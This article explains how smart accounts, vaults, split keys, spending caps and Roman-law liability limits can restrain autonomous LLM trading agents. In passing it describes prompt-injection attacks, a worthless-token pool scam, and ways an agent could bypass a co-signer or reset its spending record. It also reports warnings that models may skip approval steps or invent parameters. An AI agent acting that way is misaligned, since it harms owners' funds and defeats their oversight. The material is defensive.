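# Smart contracts and blockchain wallets as controls on autonomous trading agents

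## Trading agents, wallets and smart contracts

An autonomous trading agent is software that decides for itself what to buy and sell with its owner's money. Most of these agents now run on a language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT and Claude. The owner, a person or firm, describes a goal in ordinary words, and the agent reads market data, picks trades and places them.

Many of these agents trade on a blockchain, a record of accounts and transactions. A large network of computers keeps identical copies of the record, and no bank is in charge. A program can open an account in seconds without showing identification. Blockchains such as Ethereum also run smart contracts, which are stored programs that hold assets and move them only as their code allows. An owner can use a smart contract to set limits on an agent that the agent cannot change. How well this works depends on details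 of keys, accounts and transactions.

### Keys and accounts

Ethereum has two kinds of account. Whoever holds an ordinary account's private key, a secret number of 64 hexadecimal characters used to sign transactions, controls the account. Wallet software derives a public key from the private key, and the account's address from the public key, but nobody can work out the private key from the address. According to *Ethereum accounts*, a page of the network's developer guide, people hold keys rather than the cryptocurrency itself, which stays on the ledger.

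The other kind, a contract account, has no private key. It is controlled by its code, which stays fixed after deployment, and it acts only when a transaction triggers it. A smart account is a wallet built as a contract account. Because it is a program, it can apply rules before it acts on a signature, such as a spending cap or a list of permitted recipients.

Since an upgrade in 2025, an ordinary account can also use a contract's code by signing an authorisation that points to the contract. The original private key still has full control of the account, and whoever holds it can sign a new authorisation that changes or clears the pointer. An owner who adds rules this way must therefore still keep that key away from the agent.

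### A swap of 500 dollars

Suppose an owner tells an agent to exchange 500 dollars of USDC for ether, Ethereum's own currency, when ether costs 2,500 dollars. USDC is a stablecoin, a token whose issuer aims to keep it worth one dollar. The agent trades without a broker, using a decentralised exchange, which is a smart contract that fills trades from a pool of tokens deposited by other users.

The agent starts by reading prices. Many exchange contracts set the price by requiring the product of the two balances in the pool to stay the same after each trade. If a pool holds *x* dollars of USDC and *y* ether, a trader who puts in *d* dollars gets *y* × *d* / (*x* + *d*) ether, before the exchange's commission. With 1,000,000 USDC and 400 ether in the pool, 500 dollars buys 0.1999 ether, slightly less than the 0.2 it would buy at the going price. In the same pool, 100,000 dollars would buy only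 36.4 ether, compared with 40 at the going price. The difference between the price expected and the price received is called slippage. It grows with the size of the trade, and can also grow if other people trade between the quote and the settlement.

The agent therefore sets a minimum amount of ether it will accept. If the minimum is 0.198 ether, slippage can cost the owner at most 0.002 ether, or 5 dollars. If ether jumps to 2,600 dollars before the trade goes through, the swap would yield only about 0.192 ether, so the exchange contract would cancel it.

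The next step is the transaction, which contains the sender's address, the recipient's address (here the exchange contract), a counter that prevents anyone from submitting the same signed transaction twice, limits on the fee, and a data field, according to *Transactions*, another page of the Ethereum guide. The data field gives the function to run and the amounts, in hexadecimal. USDC is counted in millionths of a dollar, so 500 dollars is entered as 500,000,000. An extra zero would make it 5,000 dollars, and the network would accept that too if the account held enough. A person asked to approve the raw data can hardly tell what it will do, a weakness known as blind signing. Some wallets now translate the data into a sentence that gives the amount paid and the minimum received.

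The wallet must grant the exchange contract a token allowance, which is permission to take up to a set amount, before the contract can take the USDC. Coinbase's *Wallet MCP*, a tool that connects an AI assistant to its owner's wallet, can submit the allowance and the trade as one batch, so either both go through or neither does. Any unused allowance remains after the trade. If the agent allows 10,000 dollars for a swap of 500, the exchange contract can still take another 9,500, and someone who exploits a flaw in that contract could take it too.

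Once the transaction is signed with the private key, it goes out to the network and waits in a pool. A validator, one of the computers that assemble and check the ledger, then includes it in a block. The sender pays a fee in proportion to the computing work, which Ethereum measures in units of gas. In the guide's worked example, a plain transfer uses 21,000 units at 200 gwei each (a gwei is a billionth of an ether), so the fee is 0.0042 ether, or 10.50 dollars at the price assumed here. A swap runs more code. If it used 150,000 units, the fee at that rate would be 75 dollars, or 15% of the whole trade; at 2 gwei it would be 75 cents. An agent that often trades small amounts can therefore lose more to fees than to bad trading decisions.

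When the network executes the block, the exchange contract takes the 500 USDC, checks the output against the minimum and pays out the ether. If the check fails, the transaction reverts and the USDC stays where it was. The fee is still spent because the validators did the computation either way, as MetaMask's *Why did I pay gas fees for a failed transaction?* explains. A successful swap becomes harder to reverse as the network confirms its block. Once the block is final, only an attack costing many billions of dollars could alter it.

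This swap needed no outside information because the pool sets its own price. A rule such as "spend no more than 1,000 dollars a day, in any token" requires the dollar price of each token. A smart contract can read only what is on the blockchain, so it depends on an oracle, a service that supplies it with outside facts such as market prices. If the oracle wrongly reports ether at 1,250 dollars when the market price is 2,500, a cap of 1,000 dollars lets through 0.8 ether, which is worth 2,000 dollars.

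### What an ordinary key gives away

Ethereum's record of an account has four fields: a transaction counter, a balance, and two that refer to stored data and code. In an ordinary account the last two are empty, so the record has no place for a spending limit, a purpose or the intended signer's name. The network carries out a transaction if the signature matches the account, the counter is right and the balance covers the cost.

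An owner who gives an agent the key to an account holding 50,000 dollars so that it can swap 500 gives it control of the full 50,000. The agent can send the money anywhere, grant allowances to any contract, and sign messages in the owner's name. Telling it to stay under 500 dollars doesn't prevent it from spending more. The owner also can't revoke the key, because there is no way to be sure every copy has been deleted. The only remedy is to move the funds to a new account before someone else takes them. Session keys, which can sign only certain actions and expire after a time, exist largely to avoid this situation.

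Mistakes are just as hard to reverse. If an agent sends money to the wrong address, only the holder of that address's key can return it, and there is no card company to dispute the charge with. A bad swap is a completed trade with a pool of other people's money, so undoing it means trading back at the current price and paying a second fee.

### Trading bots and language-model agents

People gave software the keys to their wallets long before language models. A trading bot follows fixed rules, such as buying $20 of ether every morning or selling if the price falls by 10%. Bots lose money through bugs and bad rules, but an owner can read the rules and work out the worst the bot is likely to do.

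The owner of an agent knows its goal but doesn't know in advance which trades it will make. In an example from Coinbase, the owner asks an agent to buy ether at the best time of day. The agent pulls 30 days of hourly prices, looks for the hour when ether has tended to be cheapest, and schedules a $20 purchase at that hour every day for two weeks. A bot could make these purchases, which can total no more than $280. But the agent chose the hour, and a differently worded request might have led it to choose another amount or another coin.

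Because agents also read text, they are vulnerable to prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in a web page, a token's description or a data feed to make the agent act against its owner. A language model receives the attacker's instructions in the same form as its owner's, and it may follow the attacker's instead.

Coinbase warns that, without guidance, a model using its Wallet MCP may call a tool that moves money without telling the user, skip the approval step, or invent parameters. The company therefore supplies a file of instructions for the assistant to read, but it doesn't rely on instructions alone and also makes the owner approve every transaction in the wallet. The instructions make good behaviour more likely, but only the approval requirement stops a transfer when the model ignores them. The drawback is that an agent that must wait for a person to approve every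 trade has little autonomy.

### From regulating bots to paying robots

The idea of using smart contracts to restrain AI is about as old as Ethereum. In 2015, the year the network started, the AI researcher Steve Omohundro discussed it in a set of lecture slides, *Regulating AI and Robotics*. He pointed to the "flash crash" of May 2010, when US share prices fell 9%, and to an estimate that software already made half of all share trades. He asked who would answer for a bot's actions, how anyone would track the history of events, and how to regulate software that moves so fast. His last slide lists technologies that smart contracts might provide, among them audit trails, identity, the rejection of rogue bots, limits on replication, and the termination and reversal of contracts, but doesn't explain how any of them would work. Reversal looks the hardest, because nobody can undo a payment on the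 ledger, so a contract would have to provide for a refund in advance.

Roboticists then used the same tools for nearly the opposite purpose, to let machines pay and be paid. Arduengo and Sentis (2018), in *The Robot Economy*, proposed that one robot could post a request as a smart contract, another could do the job, and the network could check the result and release the payment. They saw no justification for giving property rights to robots and wanted robots to act only as intermediaries under contract. However, the computers of a blockchain can check a signature or a balance but not whether a robot has cleaned a floor, so the payment would depend on an oracle.

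Cardenas and Kim (2019), in *Robonomics*, explained why a robot would use a blockchain wallet. A credit card requires identity papers, a credit score and a postal address, while a wallet address requires only a key. They traced the smart contract to Nick Szabo, who in the 1990s described "a computerized transaction protocol that executes the terms of a contract". They also listed irreversibility as a property of cryptocurrencies.

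*Self-employment for autonomous robots using smart contracts* (Castelló Ferrer, Berman and colleagues, 2022) describes Gaka-chu, an industrial robot arm that paints Japanese characters on canvas and has its own Ethereum wallet. Between March and September 2021 it took a start-up loan from human investors, sold four paintings at online auction, ordered supplies, paid a human assistant and repaid the loan. Earlier projects had gone less far. In one by Samsung and IBM, a washing machine ordered its own detergent but had no control over the money. Gaka-chu still had little to decide. It painted the day's most searched phrase on Google and bought canvases when its stock fell to one. It was closer to a bot with its own income than to an agent, and four sales in a laboratory project are weak evidence of what would happen with larger sums and freer choices.

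### Wallets for agents in late 2026

By late 2026 several large companies offered agent wallets. Reppel and Nickerson (2026), in *Introducing Agentic Wallets*, announced Coinbase's version in February, arguing that agents could recommend a trade but not execute one. Coinbase describes it as a standalone wallet with built-in spending limits that can hold stablecoins and trade tokens on Base, a network built on top of Ethereum. Circle (2026), the issuer of USDC, launched its Agent Stack in May. According to Circle's *Agent Wallets*, the wallets in the stack split the key into two shares, both needed to sign, and show neither to the agent. Owners can set spending limits and lists of allowed addresses, and Circle advises those who try autonomous trading to start small. MetaMask, best known for its wallet app, has an agent wallet that can swap tokens, take leveraged positions and bet on prediction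 markets. It simulates supported transactions and scans them for threats before sending them.

All three companies can keep the private key where the agent never sees it. In the server wallets that MetaMask describes, the agent holds only a login key, which identifies who is requesting a signature. The private key stays in a sealed part of a server, where software applies the owner's policy before signing. The owner can choose "Guard Mode", which has allowlists and a limit on outflows over any 24 hours, or "Beast Mode", which keeps only the threat scanning. According to MetaMask's *Architecture*, these modes apply only to keys held on the server. An owner may instead store the wallet's recovery phrase, from which software can regenerate the private key, on the computer that runs the wallet software. If the agent can read that computer's settings, the owner has in effect given it an ordinary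 private key.

Coinbase also lets an agent trade through a customer's exchange account, where the company's servers enforce the trading limits, as The Paypers' *Coinbase adds Agent Controls for AI trading* reported in November. The owner of such an account relies on Coinbase to apply the rules, while the owner of a smart account relies on published code and whoever wrote it.

Owners want wallets and smart contracts to do three things. The first is to supervise the agent, which means limiting its trades and being able to tighten those limits or stop the agent altogether. The second is to keep the agent's money separate from the owner's, so that a mistake or theft can lose no more than the sum set aside. The third is to trace each trade to the agent that made it and to that agent's owner. An ordinary account does a little of the third and none of the others. The ledger shows which address signed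 a transaction, but not who or what was using the key.

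## How much the agent may decide on its own

Before setting any limits, an owner must decide how much the agent may do without asking. Engineers have long graded machines this way. In 2016, for example, the US Department of Transportation sorted automated cars into six levels, from level 0, where the human driver does everything, to level 5, where the car can drive itself wherever a person could. Writers on finance have borrowed the idea. *Governing Agentic AI in FinTech* (2026) distinguishes between trading agents that may retrieve market data, propose trades, submit approved orders, or "execute and adapt" by themselves.

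A single scale of this kind leaves out how much damage the agent can do. Two agents may both trade without asking, but one holds the key to its owner's savings while the other uses a wallet that releases at most 1,000 dollars a day. Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues point out in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) that a fully autonomous agent that only reads data is less risky than an assistant that drafts a wire transfer for one-click approval. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (Algithami, 2026), a survey of 317 works, grades what the agent does separately from the safeguards on it.

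### What the agent does

Algithami describes five patterns. In the first, read-only analysis, the agent studies prices and accounts and reports to its owner. It can't move money, though it can still cause a loss if false data or planted text leads it to give bad advice.

In the second, simulation and proposal, the agent drafts a trade, tests it on a copy of the blockchain and shows the expected result to the owner, who then signs the trade. The safety of this approach depends on how clear the preview is and how carefully the owner checks it.

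Delegated execution is the first pattern in which the agent trades by itself. The agent signs with a session key, and the owner's smart account rejects any transaction outside the limits attached to that key. Autonomous signing goes further by letting the agent start any trade that a broad policy allows, without a person approving each one. Even here, Algithami recommends keeping the private key in a separate signing service, as MetaMask's server wallets do.

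The fifth pattern, multi-agent workflows, divides the work among several agents. In Algithami's example of a shared treasury, five agents propose investments, seven assess the risks and vote, and one carries out whatever a smart contract has recorded as approved. Algithami puts this pattern last in order of authority and risk, but each agent in it has less power than a single agent that signs for itself. The main danger is that the agents collude. They could also all make the same mistake. If the seven risk assessors are built on the same model, the same prompt injection may mislead them all.

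Autonomous signing and human approval can overlap in practice. Algithami's worked example of autonomous signing is an agent that rebalances a portfolio, using a wallet that splits its key into three shares and needs two of them to sign. In the sample log, the owner still approves a 5,000-dollar swap on a phone.

### What guards the money

Algithami's other scale has four levels:

- **L0:** The agent has direct access to a private key and can sign anything. Early trading scripts often worked this way by default.
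- **L1:** A smart account restricts the agent's key with fixed rules on which contracts and functions it may call and how much it may spend.
- **L2:** A policy engine, a separate program that runs outside the blockchain, also vets each proposal. It simulates the trade, scores the risk and looks for unusual behaviour. The signer acts only if the engine has approved.
- **L3:** Signing moves into secure hardware, or several parties each hold a share of the key. High-value actions need more than one approval, and the owner has procedures for revoking and recovering keys.

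Each level keeps the controls of the one before. In a hypothetical example, the agent makes the earlier swap of 500 dollars of USDC for ether from an account that holds 50,000 dollars. From L1 up, the smart account lets the agent call only one exchange's swap function and spend up to 1,000 dollars a day. From L2 up, the policy engine also rejects any trade that sends the ether outside the account or pays over 0.5% more than the market price.

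| Level | Who proposes | Who signs | Checks | What one compromised part can cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | Agent | Agent, with the private key | Valid signature, sufficient balance | Agent or key: $50,000 |
| L1 | Agent | Agent, with a session key | Permitted contract and function, $1,000 daily cap | Agent or session key: $1,000 a day |
| L2 | Agent | A signer that requires the policy engine's approval | As L1, plus simulation, price, recipient and risk score | Agent: about $5 a day. Signing key: $1,000 a day |
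| L3 | Agent | Secure hardware, or holders of several key shares | As L2, plus extra approvals for high-value trades | Agent: about $5 a day. One key share: nothing. Secure hardware: $1,000 a day |

The largest drop in possible losses comes at L1, where a theft that goes unnoticed for a week costs 7,000 dollars instead of 50,000. A thief with the agent's key can still steal the whole daily allowance, because many swap functions let the caller choose who receives the ether and accept almost any price. The higher levels mostly stop a misled agent from wasting its allowance. If the agent and the policy engine fail together, perhaps because they share a server, the loss goes back up to 1,000 dollars a day.

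The figures exclude fees, bugs in the smart account's code, and bad investments. For example, an agent at L3 can still buy ether at a fair price the day before it falls by 20%.

Real systems don't always fit one level. Algithami's sample settings for an active trading agent split the key into shares, as at L3, but turn off the simulation that L2 requires and aim for a response within 100 milliseconds. The agent may trade 100,000 dollars at a time with slippage of up to 2%, so a bad price can cost 2,000 dollars per trade. A cautious agent may trade 10,000 dollars at a time with slippage of up to 0.5%, so a bad price can cost 50 dollars.

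The numbering also varies between papers. The highest number means the most protection in Algithami's scale, but the most freedom in *SoK* (2026), a review of security for agents that handle money. A Level 3 agent in *SoK* runs a portfolio with nobody approving its transactions.

### When the strategy itself is a contract

An owner can also put the whole strategy in a smart contract, which leaves the software nothing to decide. *Towards Private On-Chain Algorithmic Trading* (Kocaoğullar, Gervais and Livshits, 2021) begins with a contract of a dozen lines that gets the current price from an oracle and compares it with the average of past prices. The contract sells if the price is a set percentage above the average and buys if it is a set percentage below. Anyone can check or copy the rule because the contract is public.

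The Chainbot system kept the valuable part of its trading rule secret. The rule used Bollinger Bands, which are lines drawn a number of standard deviations above and below a moving average. One contract calculated the bands from oracle prices. A program outside the blockchain held the secret settings, such as how close to a band the price had to come, and decided whether to trade. It then produced a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a calculation followed the stated rule without revealing the secret settings. Another contract checked the proof, and the outside program placed the trade on a private exchange.

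Over 1,000 runs, a round took 48.4 seconds on average. Producing the proof took less than a second, and nearly all the rest was spent waiting for the blockchain. Each round used about 473,000 units of gas, which cost about 150 dollars in August 2021, or 15 cents each for 1,000 users sharing the bot. A round would cost about 2.40 dollars at the prices assumed earlier for the cheaper swap, which were 2 gwei per unit of gas and 2,500 dollars per ether.

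Chainbot's proof covered only the trading decision. The outside program also handled users' funds and could have stolen or withheld them. Users had no direct way to confirm that the program had made the trade it had proved it should make.

A rule like Chainbot's suits a smart contract because it is a short calculation on a few numbers. Every computer that checks the blockchain must repeat the calculation and get the same result, so a contract can't fetch the news or keep its inputs private. Running a language model there would also be far too expensive. Ethereum charges 5 units of gas for a multiplication and 3 for an addition. A small model with 8 billion parameters does roughly one of each per parameter for every token (a word or part of a word) it writes. That comes to 64 billion units of gas per token, which would cost about 320,000 dollars at a gas price of 2 gwei and be far too much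 for a single block.

Putting the model and its instructions on the blockchain would let attackers test prompt injections until one worked. A zero-knowledge proof could in principle show that a particular model gave a particular answer, but not that the answer was sensible. The model therefore runs off the blockchain and chooses the trades, while the contract enforces limits it can check with simple arithmetic, such as spending caps, allowlists, expiry times and minimum prices.

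### Raising and lowering the level

Algithami advises owners to start with read-only or simulated trading and to widen the agent's powers as they gain experience. This limits early losses. For example, an owner could set a cap of 500 dollars a day and double it after every month without problems. A faulty agent could then lose at most 500 dollars a day in the first month, while the cap for a reliable one would reach 32,000 dollars a day after six months.

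A more capable model doesn't automatically get a higher cap. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) treats an agent's permitted level of autonomy as a choice about how much the organisation will answer for, and predicts that most applications will stay on the lower three of its five levels. In *The Digital Apprentice* (2026), each skill has its own level, so a trading agent might be allowed to swap USDC for ether unaided but still have to ask before borrowing. Promotion requires both evidence of competence and a recorded human decision, so the agent can't promote itself, while demotion is automatic when quality drops. Making demotion easier is sensible because a mistaken demotion usually leads to some missed trades, while a mistaken promotion can lose everything up to the new cap.

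An owner is unlikely to wait long enough for profit to be reliable evidence for promoting an agent. *Can We Stop the Backtest Yet?* (Benhamou, Ohana and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 combinations of markets and calendar rules, such as trading at the turn of the month. The researchers randomly flipped the direction of daily returns so that no rule had a real edge, then checked the results repeatedly, as an impatient owner might. In 94.5% of 3,000 runs, at least one worthless rule passed the usual 5% significance test at some point.

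None of the rules passed a stricter test, which divides a fixed allowance for error among them. When the researchers planted a real edge worth 14.4% a year before costs, this test found it in 70.1% of runs, and the median detection took 2,327 trading days, or more than nine years. Even a pass shows only that the rule had an edge at some point in the past.

It takes less time to see whether an agent follows its rules than whether it makes money. In *The Control Layer Behind Rule-Following Agents Trading Across Market Conditions* (2026), all four trading agents kept to their stop-loss rules, which close a position once it has lost a set amount. Only 1.5% of losses were more than one and a half times the planned size. This is good evidence that the rules worked, but not that the agents would make money.

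An owner also needs to know how the agent behaves under attack. Algithami proposes a test with five categories of prompt injection, 100 attempts in each, and a pass mark of under 1% success in every category. That sample is too small for the pass mark, because an agent that resists all 100 attempts in a category could still have a true failure rate of nearly 3%. It takes about 300 attempts without a failure to be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%. A 1% rate is also not very safe against an attacker who can keep trying. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 63%.

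Evidence can also go out of date. Hsu and colleagues would void an agent's assessment if its model changed in a way that could alter the behaviour tested, or if the agent gained a more consequential kind of action. Few owners will keep the same model for the nine years that the strict profit test needed. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, adds that the market can change while the agent stays the same. If the owner tested the agent in calm markets and prices start to swing violently, Shajari's system can cut the agent's limits, require human approval, or let it only make recommendations. The system also rejects queued orders that it authorised under the old limits. So far Shajari has tested this only with a simulated broker.

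### Objections to going step by step

A good record with small sums may not predict what happens with large ones. Larger trades incur more slippage, and simulated trades never move the market price. Attackers also have more reason to target a large account, and someone who has found a prompt injection that works may wait to use it until the cap has risen. Raising the cap in small steps deals with the slippage, because each new trade size is close to one already tried, but it doesn't stop an attacker who is willing to wait.

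Another objection is that people stop reading approval requests. An owner who gets 40 a day and spends 30 seconds on each needs 20 minutes, and will soon be tempted to tap "approve" without looking. Hsu and colleagues would therefore judge an agent's autonomy by the approval log. Approvals count as oversight if reviewers take time over requests and sometimes edit or reject them. If reviewers accept everything by reflex, the agent is classed one tier higher in autonomy, whatever its settings require. To measure attention, Hsu and colleagues suggest inserting proposals that are wrong but harmless, intercepting them before they take effect, and counting how many the reviewer catches.

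When an agent asks for approval less often, it is easier for people to take each request seriously. Algithami's cautious settings require human review only for trades above 5,000 dollars. An agent could still make ten trades of 4,900 dollars in a day without anyone seeing them, so the protection comes mainly from the daily limit of 50,000 dollars.

People are also slower than markets, which matters more for some strategies than others. In Chainbot's tests on past prices, trading once an hour instead of once a minute lowered the average return relative to holding ether by less than two percentage points. The tests used selected periods in which holding ether lost money, which makes the strategy look better, but an owner with a similar strategy could probably wait for a person to decide. An agent that trades with borrowed money often can't wait, because a lender's contract may sell its collateral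 within minutes of a price fall.

For fast strategies, a human fallback may be worse than none. Hsu and colleagues argue that an agent that trades without human approval can be safer than one that hands control to an inattentive person, if software blocks everything outside the agent's limits and the owner has tested what happens when the agent stops. If the agent holds only USDC and ether, it can stop by making no more trades. If it has borrowed against the ether, it may first have to repay the loan.

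## Keeping the agent's money apart from the owner's

An owner must decide how much money an agent can reach, as well as how freely it may trade. Because rules have gaps, an attacker may find a trade that passes every check, but the agent can lose only the money within its reach. Alqithami calls the spread of such damage the "blast radius" and treats custody, meaning who can sign for the money, as the main thing that determines it.

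### Five ways to separate the funds

The table compares five arrangements. A trade-only key is a login key from an exchange company that lets a customer's software place orders but not withdraw money. A co-signer is a second party that must approve before the wallet can sign.

| Arrangement | Who holds the key | Who can withdraw | What a compromised agent can reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second wallet with a small balance | Agent, usually with a copy for the owner | Either of them | The whole balance, at once |
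| Vault | Owner and agent hold different keys | Owner | The whole balance, but only through bad trades |
| Exchange sub-account with a trade-only key | The exchange holds the private keys, the agent a login key | Owner, through the exchange | The sub-account's balance, but only through bad trades |
| Key split between agent and co-signer | Each holds a share | The two together | Whatever the co-signer approves |
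| Key in secure hardware | The hardware | Anyone whose request passes the hardware's rules | Whatever the rules allow, or everything if there are none |

A second wallet is the easiest form of separation to set up. The owner opens a new account, sends it a small sum and gives the agent the key. Wallet apps can derive many accounts from one recovery phrase, and an agent that can read the phrase can regenerate the keys to all of them, so the agent's wallet needs its own phrase. A thief who gets the agent's key can still empty this wallet in one transaction, so only the balance limits the loss.

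A vault prevents that kind of theft. Its code lets the agent's key make swaps but sends the proceeds back to the vault, and only the owner's key can take money out. The agents in DX Terminal Pro, a 21-day deployment described later, traded from vaults. A compromised agent can still give the money away through a bad trade. For example, an attacker could create a worthless token and open an exchange pool with 100 USDC and a million of the tokens. If the agent spends 5,000 USDC there, the pricing rule described earlier gives it about 980,000 tokens, and the attacker, who owns the pool, withdraws 5,100 USDC. The next section describes limits inside the vault, such as an allowlist of tokens, that can block this trade. Some vaults also let their developer replace the code, which may let the developer withdraw the money too.

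An exchange company keeps its customers' coins in its own wallets and records who owns what in a database. A customer can usually open a sub-account with its own balance and create a trade-only key for it. An attacker can still offer an obscure coin at ten times its usual price and make the agent buy it, paying 5,000 dollars for coins worth 500. The company may notice in time and freeze the attacker's account, which nobody can do on the open ledger. But the owner depends on the company's honesty and solvency. When the exchange FTX collapsed in 2022, its customers had to claim their money in bankruptcy court.

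If the key is split, a thief who steals the agent's share can't sign alone. How much this helps against prompt injection depends on what the co-signer checks. If it confirms only that a request came from the agent, it will also approve requests from an agent that has been misled. With only two shares, losing either one freezes the money. Many owners therefore use three shares, any two of which can sign, and keep the third themselves. If the third share is stored on the agent's computer, the agent has two and can bypass the co-signer.

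Secure hardware stops anyone from copying the key. An attacker who controls the agent for an hour can request signatures during that hour, but can't keep the key and use it later. Those requests are still dangerous unless the hardware, or a program that guards it, applies rules before signing.

*AESP* (Wang, 2026) describes a software version of this guard. The software derives each agent's key from a master secret that the owner keeps, and an isolated program signs the transactions. A compromised agent can request any payment to anyone, but the program reads the amount and recipient from the transaction itself, not from the agent's description, and runs eight checks. If a request fails, the program refers it to the owner. Wang warns that the guarantee doesn't hold if the agent can access the signing functions directly. The agent must also be unable to edit the record of its past spending,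 or it could reset the total to zero.

Wang hypothesises that the checks will automatically block at least 90% of unauthorised transactions, and describes how to test this. Even at that rate, an attacker could find one kind of request that passes and repeat it until the budget runs out, so the amount in the account still matters.

### A vault with 5,000 dollars

Suppose an owner has 30,000 USDC and 8 ether at 2,500 dollars each, for a total of 50,000 dollars, and moves 5,000 USDC into a vault. The agent can trade this money but can't withdraw it. If the agent loses everything in the vault, the owner loses 5,000 dollars, or a tenth of the total. The loss is limited to this amount only if the agent can't reach the other 45,000 dollars.

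An agent can put the owner's money at risk by borrowing against it. Lending contracts let people borrow against assets they have deposited, and some let a depositor authorize another address to do so. If the owner deposits the 8 ether with a lender that advances up to 75% of its value, and authorizes the agent to borrow against it, the agent can draw 15,000 dollars. The possible loss rises to 20,000 dollars, because the owner must repay the loan or give up ether of the same value.

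A loan against the vault's own assets is less dangerous. The lending contract can normally take only the collateral, so the loan makes it more likely that the owner will lose all 5,000 dollars but doesn't increase the maximum loss. Some exchange companies, however, can bill a customer whose leveraged trades leave the account below zero.

The deposit can also expose the main wallet. To pay in USDC, the owner usually grants the vault contract a token allowance, and many apps request an unlimited one so the owner needn't approve each later deposit. The safety of the 25,000 USDC still in the main wallet then depends on the vault's code. If the agent can trigger a deposit on the owner's behalf, it can pull in the 25,000 and lose all 30,000. An allowance of exactly 5,000 avoids the problem because the first deposit uses it up. The owner should also cancel any older allowance to an address that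 the agent controls.

Automatic top-ups have the same effect, but more slowly. If a rule refills the vault to 5,000 dollars every night, an attacker can empty it again after each refill, and the main wallet has enough USDC for five. The agent triggers each refill by losing money. A fixed payment of 500 dollars a month would not depend on the agent's losses, and would put at most 11,000 dollars at risk over the first year, including the original deposit.

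With all these routes open, the agent can lose 45,000 of the 50,000 dollars: the 5,000 in the vault, the 25,000 USDC outside it and the 15,000 borrowed against the ether.

A compromised agent that cannot reach the owner's other funds can still ask for money, for example by reporting that it needs another 10,000 dollars within the hour to avoid a forced sale. An owner who has fixed the total in advance will find this request easier to refuse. The sum at risk also grows when the agent makes a profit. If the vault reaches 12,000 dollars, the agent can lose all of it unless the owner withdraws the gains.

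### The Roman peculium and the robot trader

These figures cover only money that the agent can move. The agent may also cause losses to other people, who can sue the owner. An ordinary swap leaves no debt, because both sides pay in the same transaction. But an agent might promise to deliver $20,000 of ether next week and then not have it, or use fake trades to drive up the price of a little-known token and sell it to the public.

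Some legal scholars have looked for an answer in ancient Rome, where slaves ran shops, ships and banks for their masters. Heine and Quintavalla (2023), in *Bridging the accountability gap of artificial intelligence*, explain that early Roman law didn't hold a master to his slave's contracts, and nobody could sue the slave either, so outsiders were reluctant to do business on these terms. After the second century BC, as more slaves became business managers, the praetors, the magistrates in charge of litigation, gradually gave outsiders six ways to sue the master.

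The best known of these relied on the peculium, a fund that the slave managed but the master owned. Someone who contracted with the slave could sue the master, but only up to the value of the fund. Abatino and Dari-Mattiacci, in *Agency Problems and Organizational Costs in Slave-Run Businesses*, describe this as an indirect way to get limited liability, which was its main advantage over a Roman partnership.

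The rules also set the order of payment. A master could normally deduct whatever the slave owed him before anyone else collected. If the fund held 5,000 coins, and the slave owed 3,000 to the master and 4,000 to outsiders, the outsiders had to share 2,000. Under another remedy, a master who knew about the business shared the fund with the other creditors in proportion to what each was owed. The outsiders would then receive about 2,857 coins.

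Pagallo (2013), in *The Laws of Robots*, proposed giving each robot trader a "digital peculium", a portfolio of its own. The traditional legal view treats software as a tool, so every contract it makes binds the owner, even if the software made a mistake. The owner can recover damages from the manufacturer only by proving that the software was defective when it left the manufacturer's control and that the defect caused the loss. Pagallo worried that these strict rules would discourage people from using helpful machines. Under his proposal, the owner's liability would be limited to the portfolio's value, possibly with compulsory insurance on top, and other traders would have assurance that the robot could pay.

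Other traders would need to know about the limit before making a deal. Pagallo describes how a Roman master could restrict a slave's dealings by posting a notice outside the shop, in a language local customers could read. If rain washed the notice away, the master was liable.

Anyone can look up how much a vault holds on a blockchain, but the balance doesn't protect other traders if the owner can withdraw it a minute later. Those traders need the money to stay in place until the agent has met its obligations, while an owner who suspects an attack wants to take it out immediately. A vault could serve both by letting the owner halt all trading immediately but requiring a wait of, say, seven days to withdraw the money.

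### What a court can order

The Roman limit worked because the praetors' rules bound the creditors. A vault's code limits what the agent can take out, but by itself it doesn't limit what a judge can order the owner to pay. Suppose the people who bought the little-known token lost 20,000 dollars and won their case against the owner. Even if the vault still held its 5,000 dollars, the owner would have to pay the other 15,000 from other funds. The owner would lose 40% of the original 50,000 dollars instead of 10%.

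Roman masters didn't always have limited liability either. Under three of the remedies that Heine and Quintavalla list, a master who had put a slave in charge of a ship or a business, or had ordered a particular deal, was fully liable for whatever the authorisation covered. An owner who tells an agent which markets to trade in and how much to spend looks rather like a master appointing a manager, so the Roman rules, strictly applied, might give many owners unlimited liability.

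Where the limit applied also mattered in practice to Roman traders. Zwalve's *Callistus's Case* describes a dispute from about 222 AD, in which a man named Callistus had made a contract with a slave whose owner refused to pay more than the peculium. Callistus asked the emperor Alexander Severus whether he could sue for the rest.

Under modern law, an owner's liability can also extend beyond the money in the agent's wallet. According to Digital Bytes' *Rome's 2000-year-old answer to AI liability*, a separate fund can't automatically exclude claims for fraud, negligence or breaches of sanctions. One of its examples is *Quoine v B2C2*, a dispute over cryptocurrency trades that programs made at a fallback price after a platform failure. Singapore's Court of Appeal treated the programs as mechanisms that their human operators had chosen. Another is Knight Capital, an American financial firm whose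 faulty software sent more than four million mistaken orders in 45 minutes in 2012. The firm lost over $460 million, and the US securities regulator fined it $12 million for inadequate safeguards.

The programs in the Singapore case followed fixed rules, so it is less certain how a court would treat an agent that chooses its own trades. Gong (2026), in *Agent-to-Agent Finance*, holds that the person or institution that delegates the work remains responsible. But *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) raises the possibility that an owner could avoid liability by arguing that nobody could have foreseen the agent's decision. Until courts settle the question, an owner would be unwise to rely on either the vault or this defence.

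### Companies, trusts and electronic persons

An owner who wants a legal limit on losses can put the fund in a company. For example, the owner pays 5,000 dollars into a company, which owns the vault and is the party to the agent's contracts. If the company then owes 20,000 dollars, its creditors normally bear the 15,000 that it can't pay. Courts make exceptions, such as when an owner uses the company for fraud or mixes its money with personal funds. Owners also remain liable for their own wrongdoing, which could include giving an agent money without adequate safeguards.

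*Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (2026) points out that forming a company doesn't remove liability for what an AI system did beforehand. A company may also cost too much for a small fund. If it costs 500 dollars a year to run, an agent trading 5,000 dollars has to earn 10% a year before the owner makes anything.

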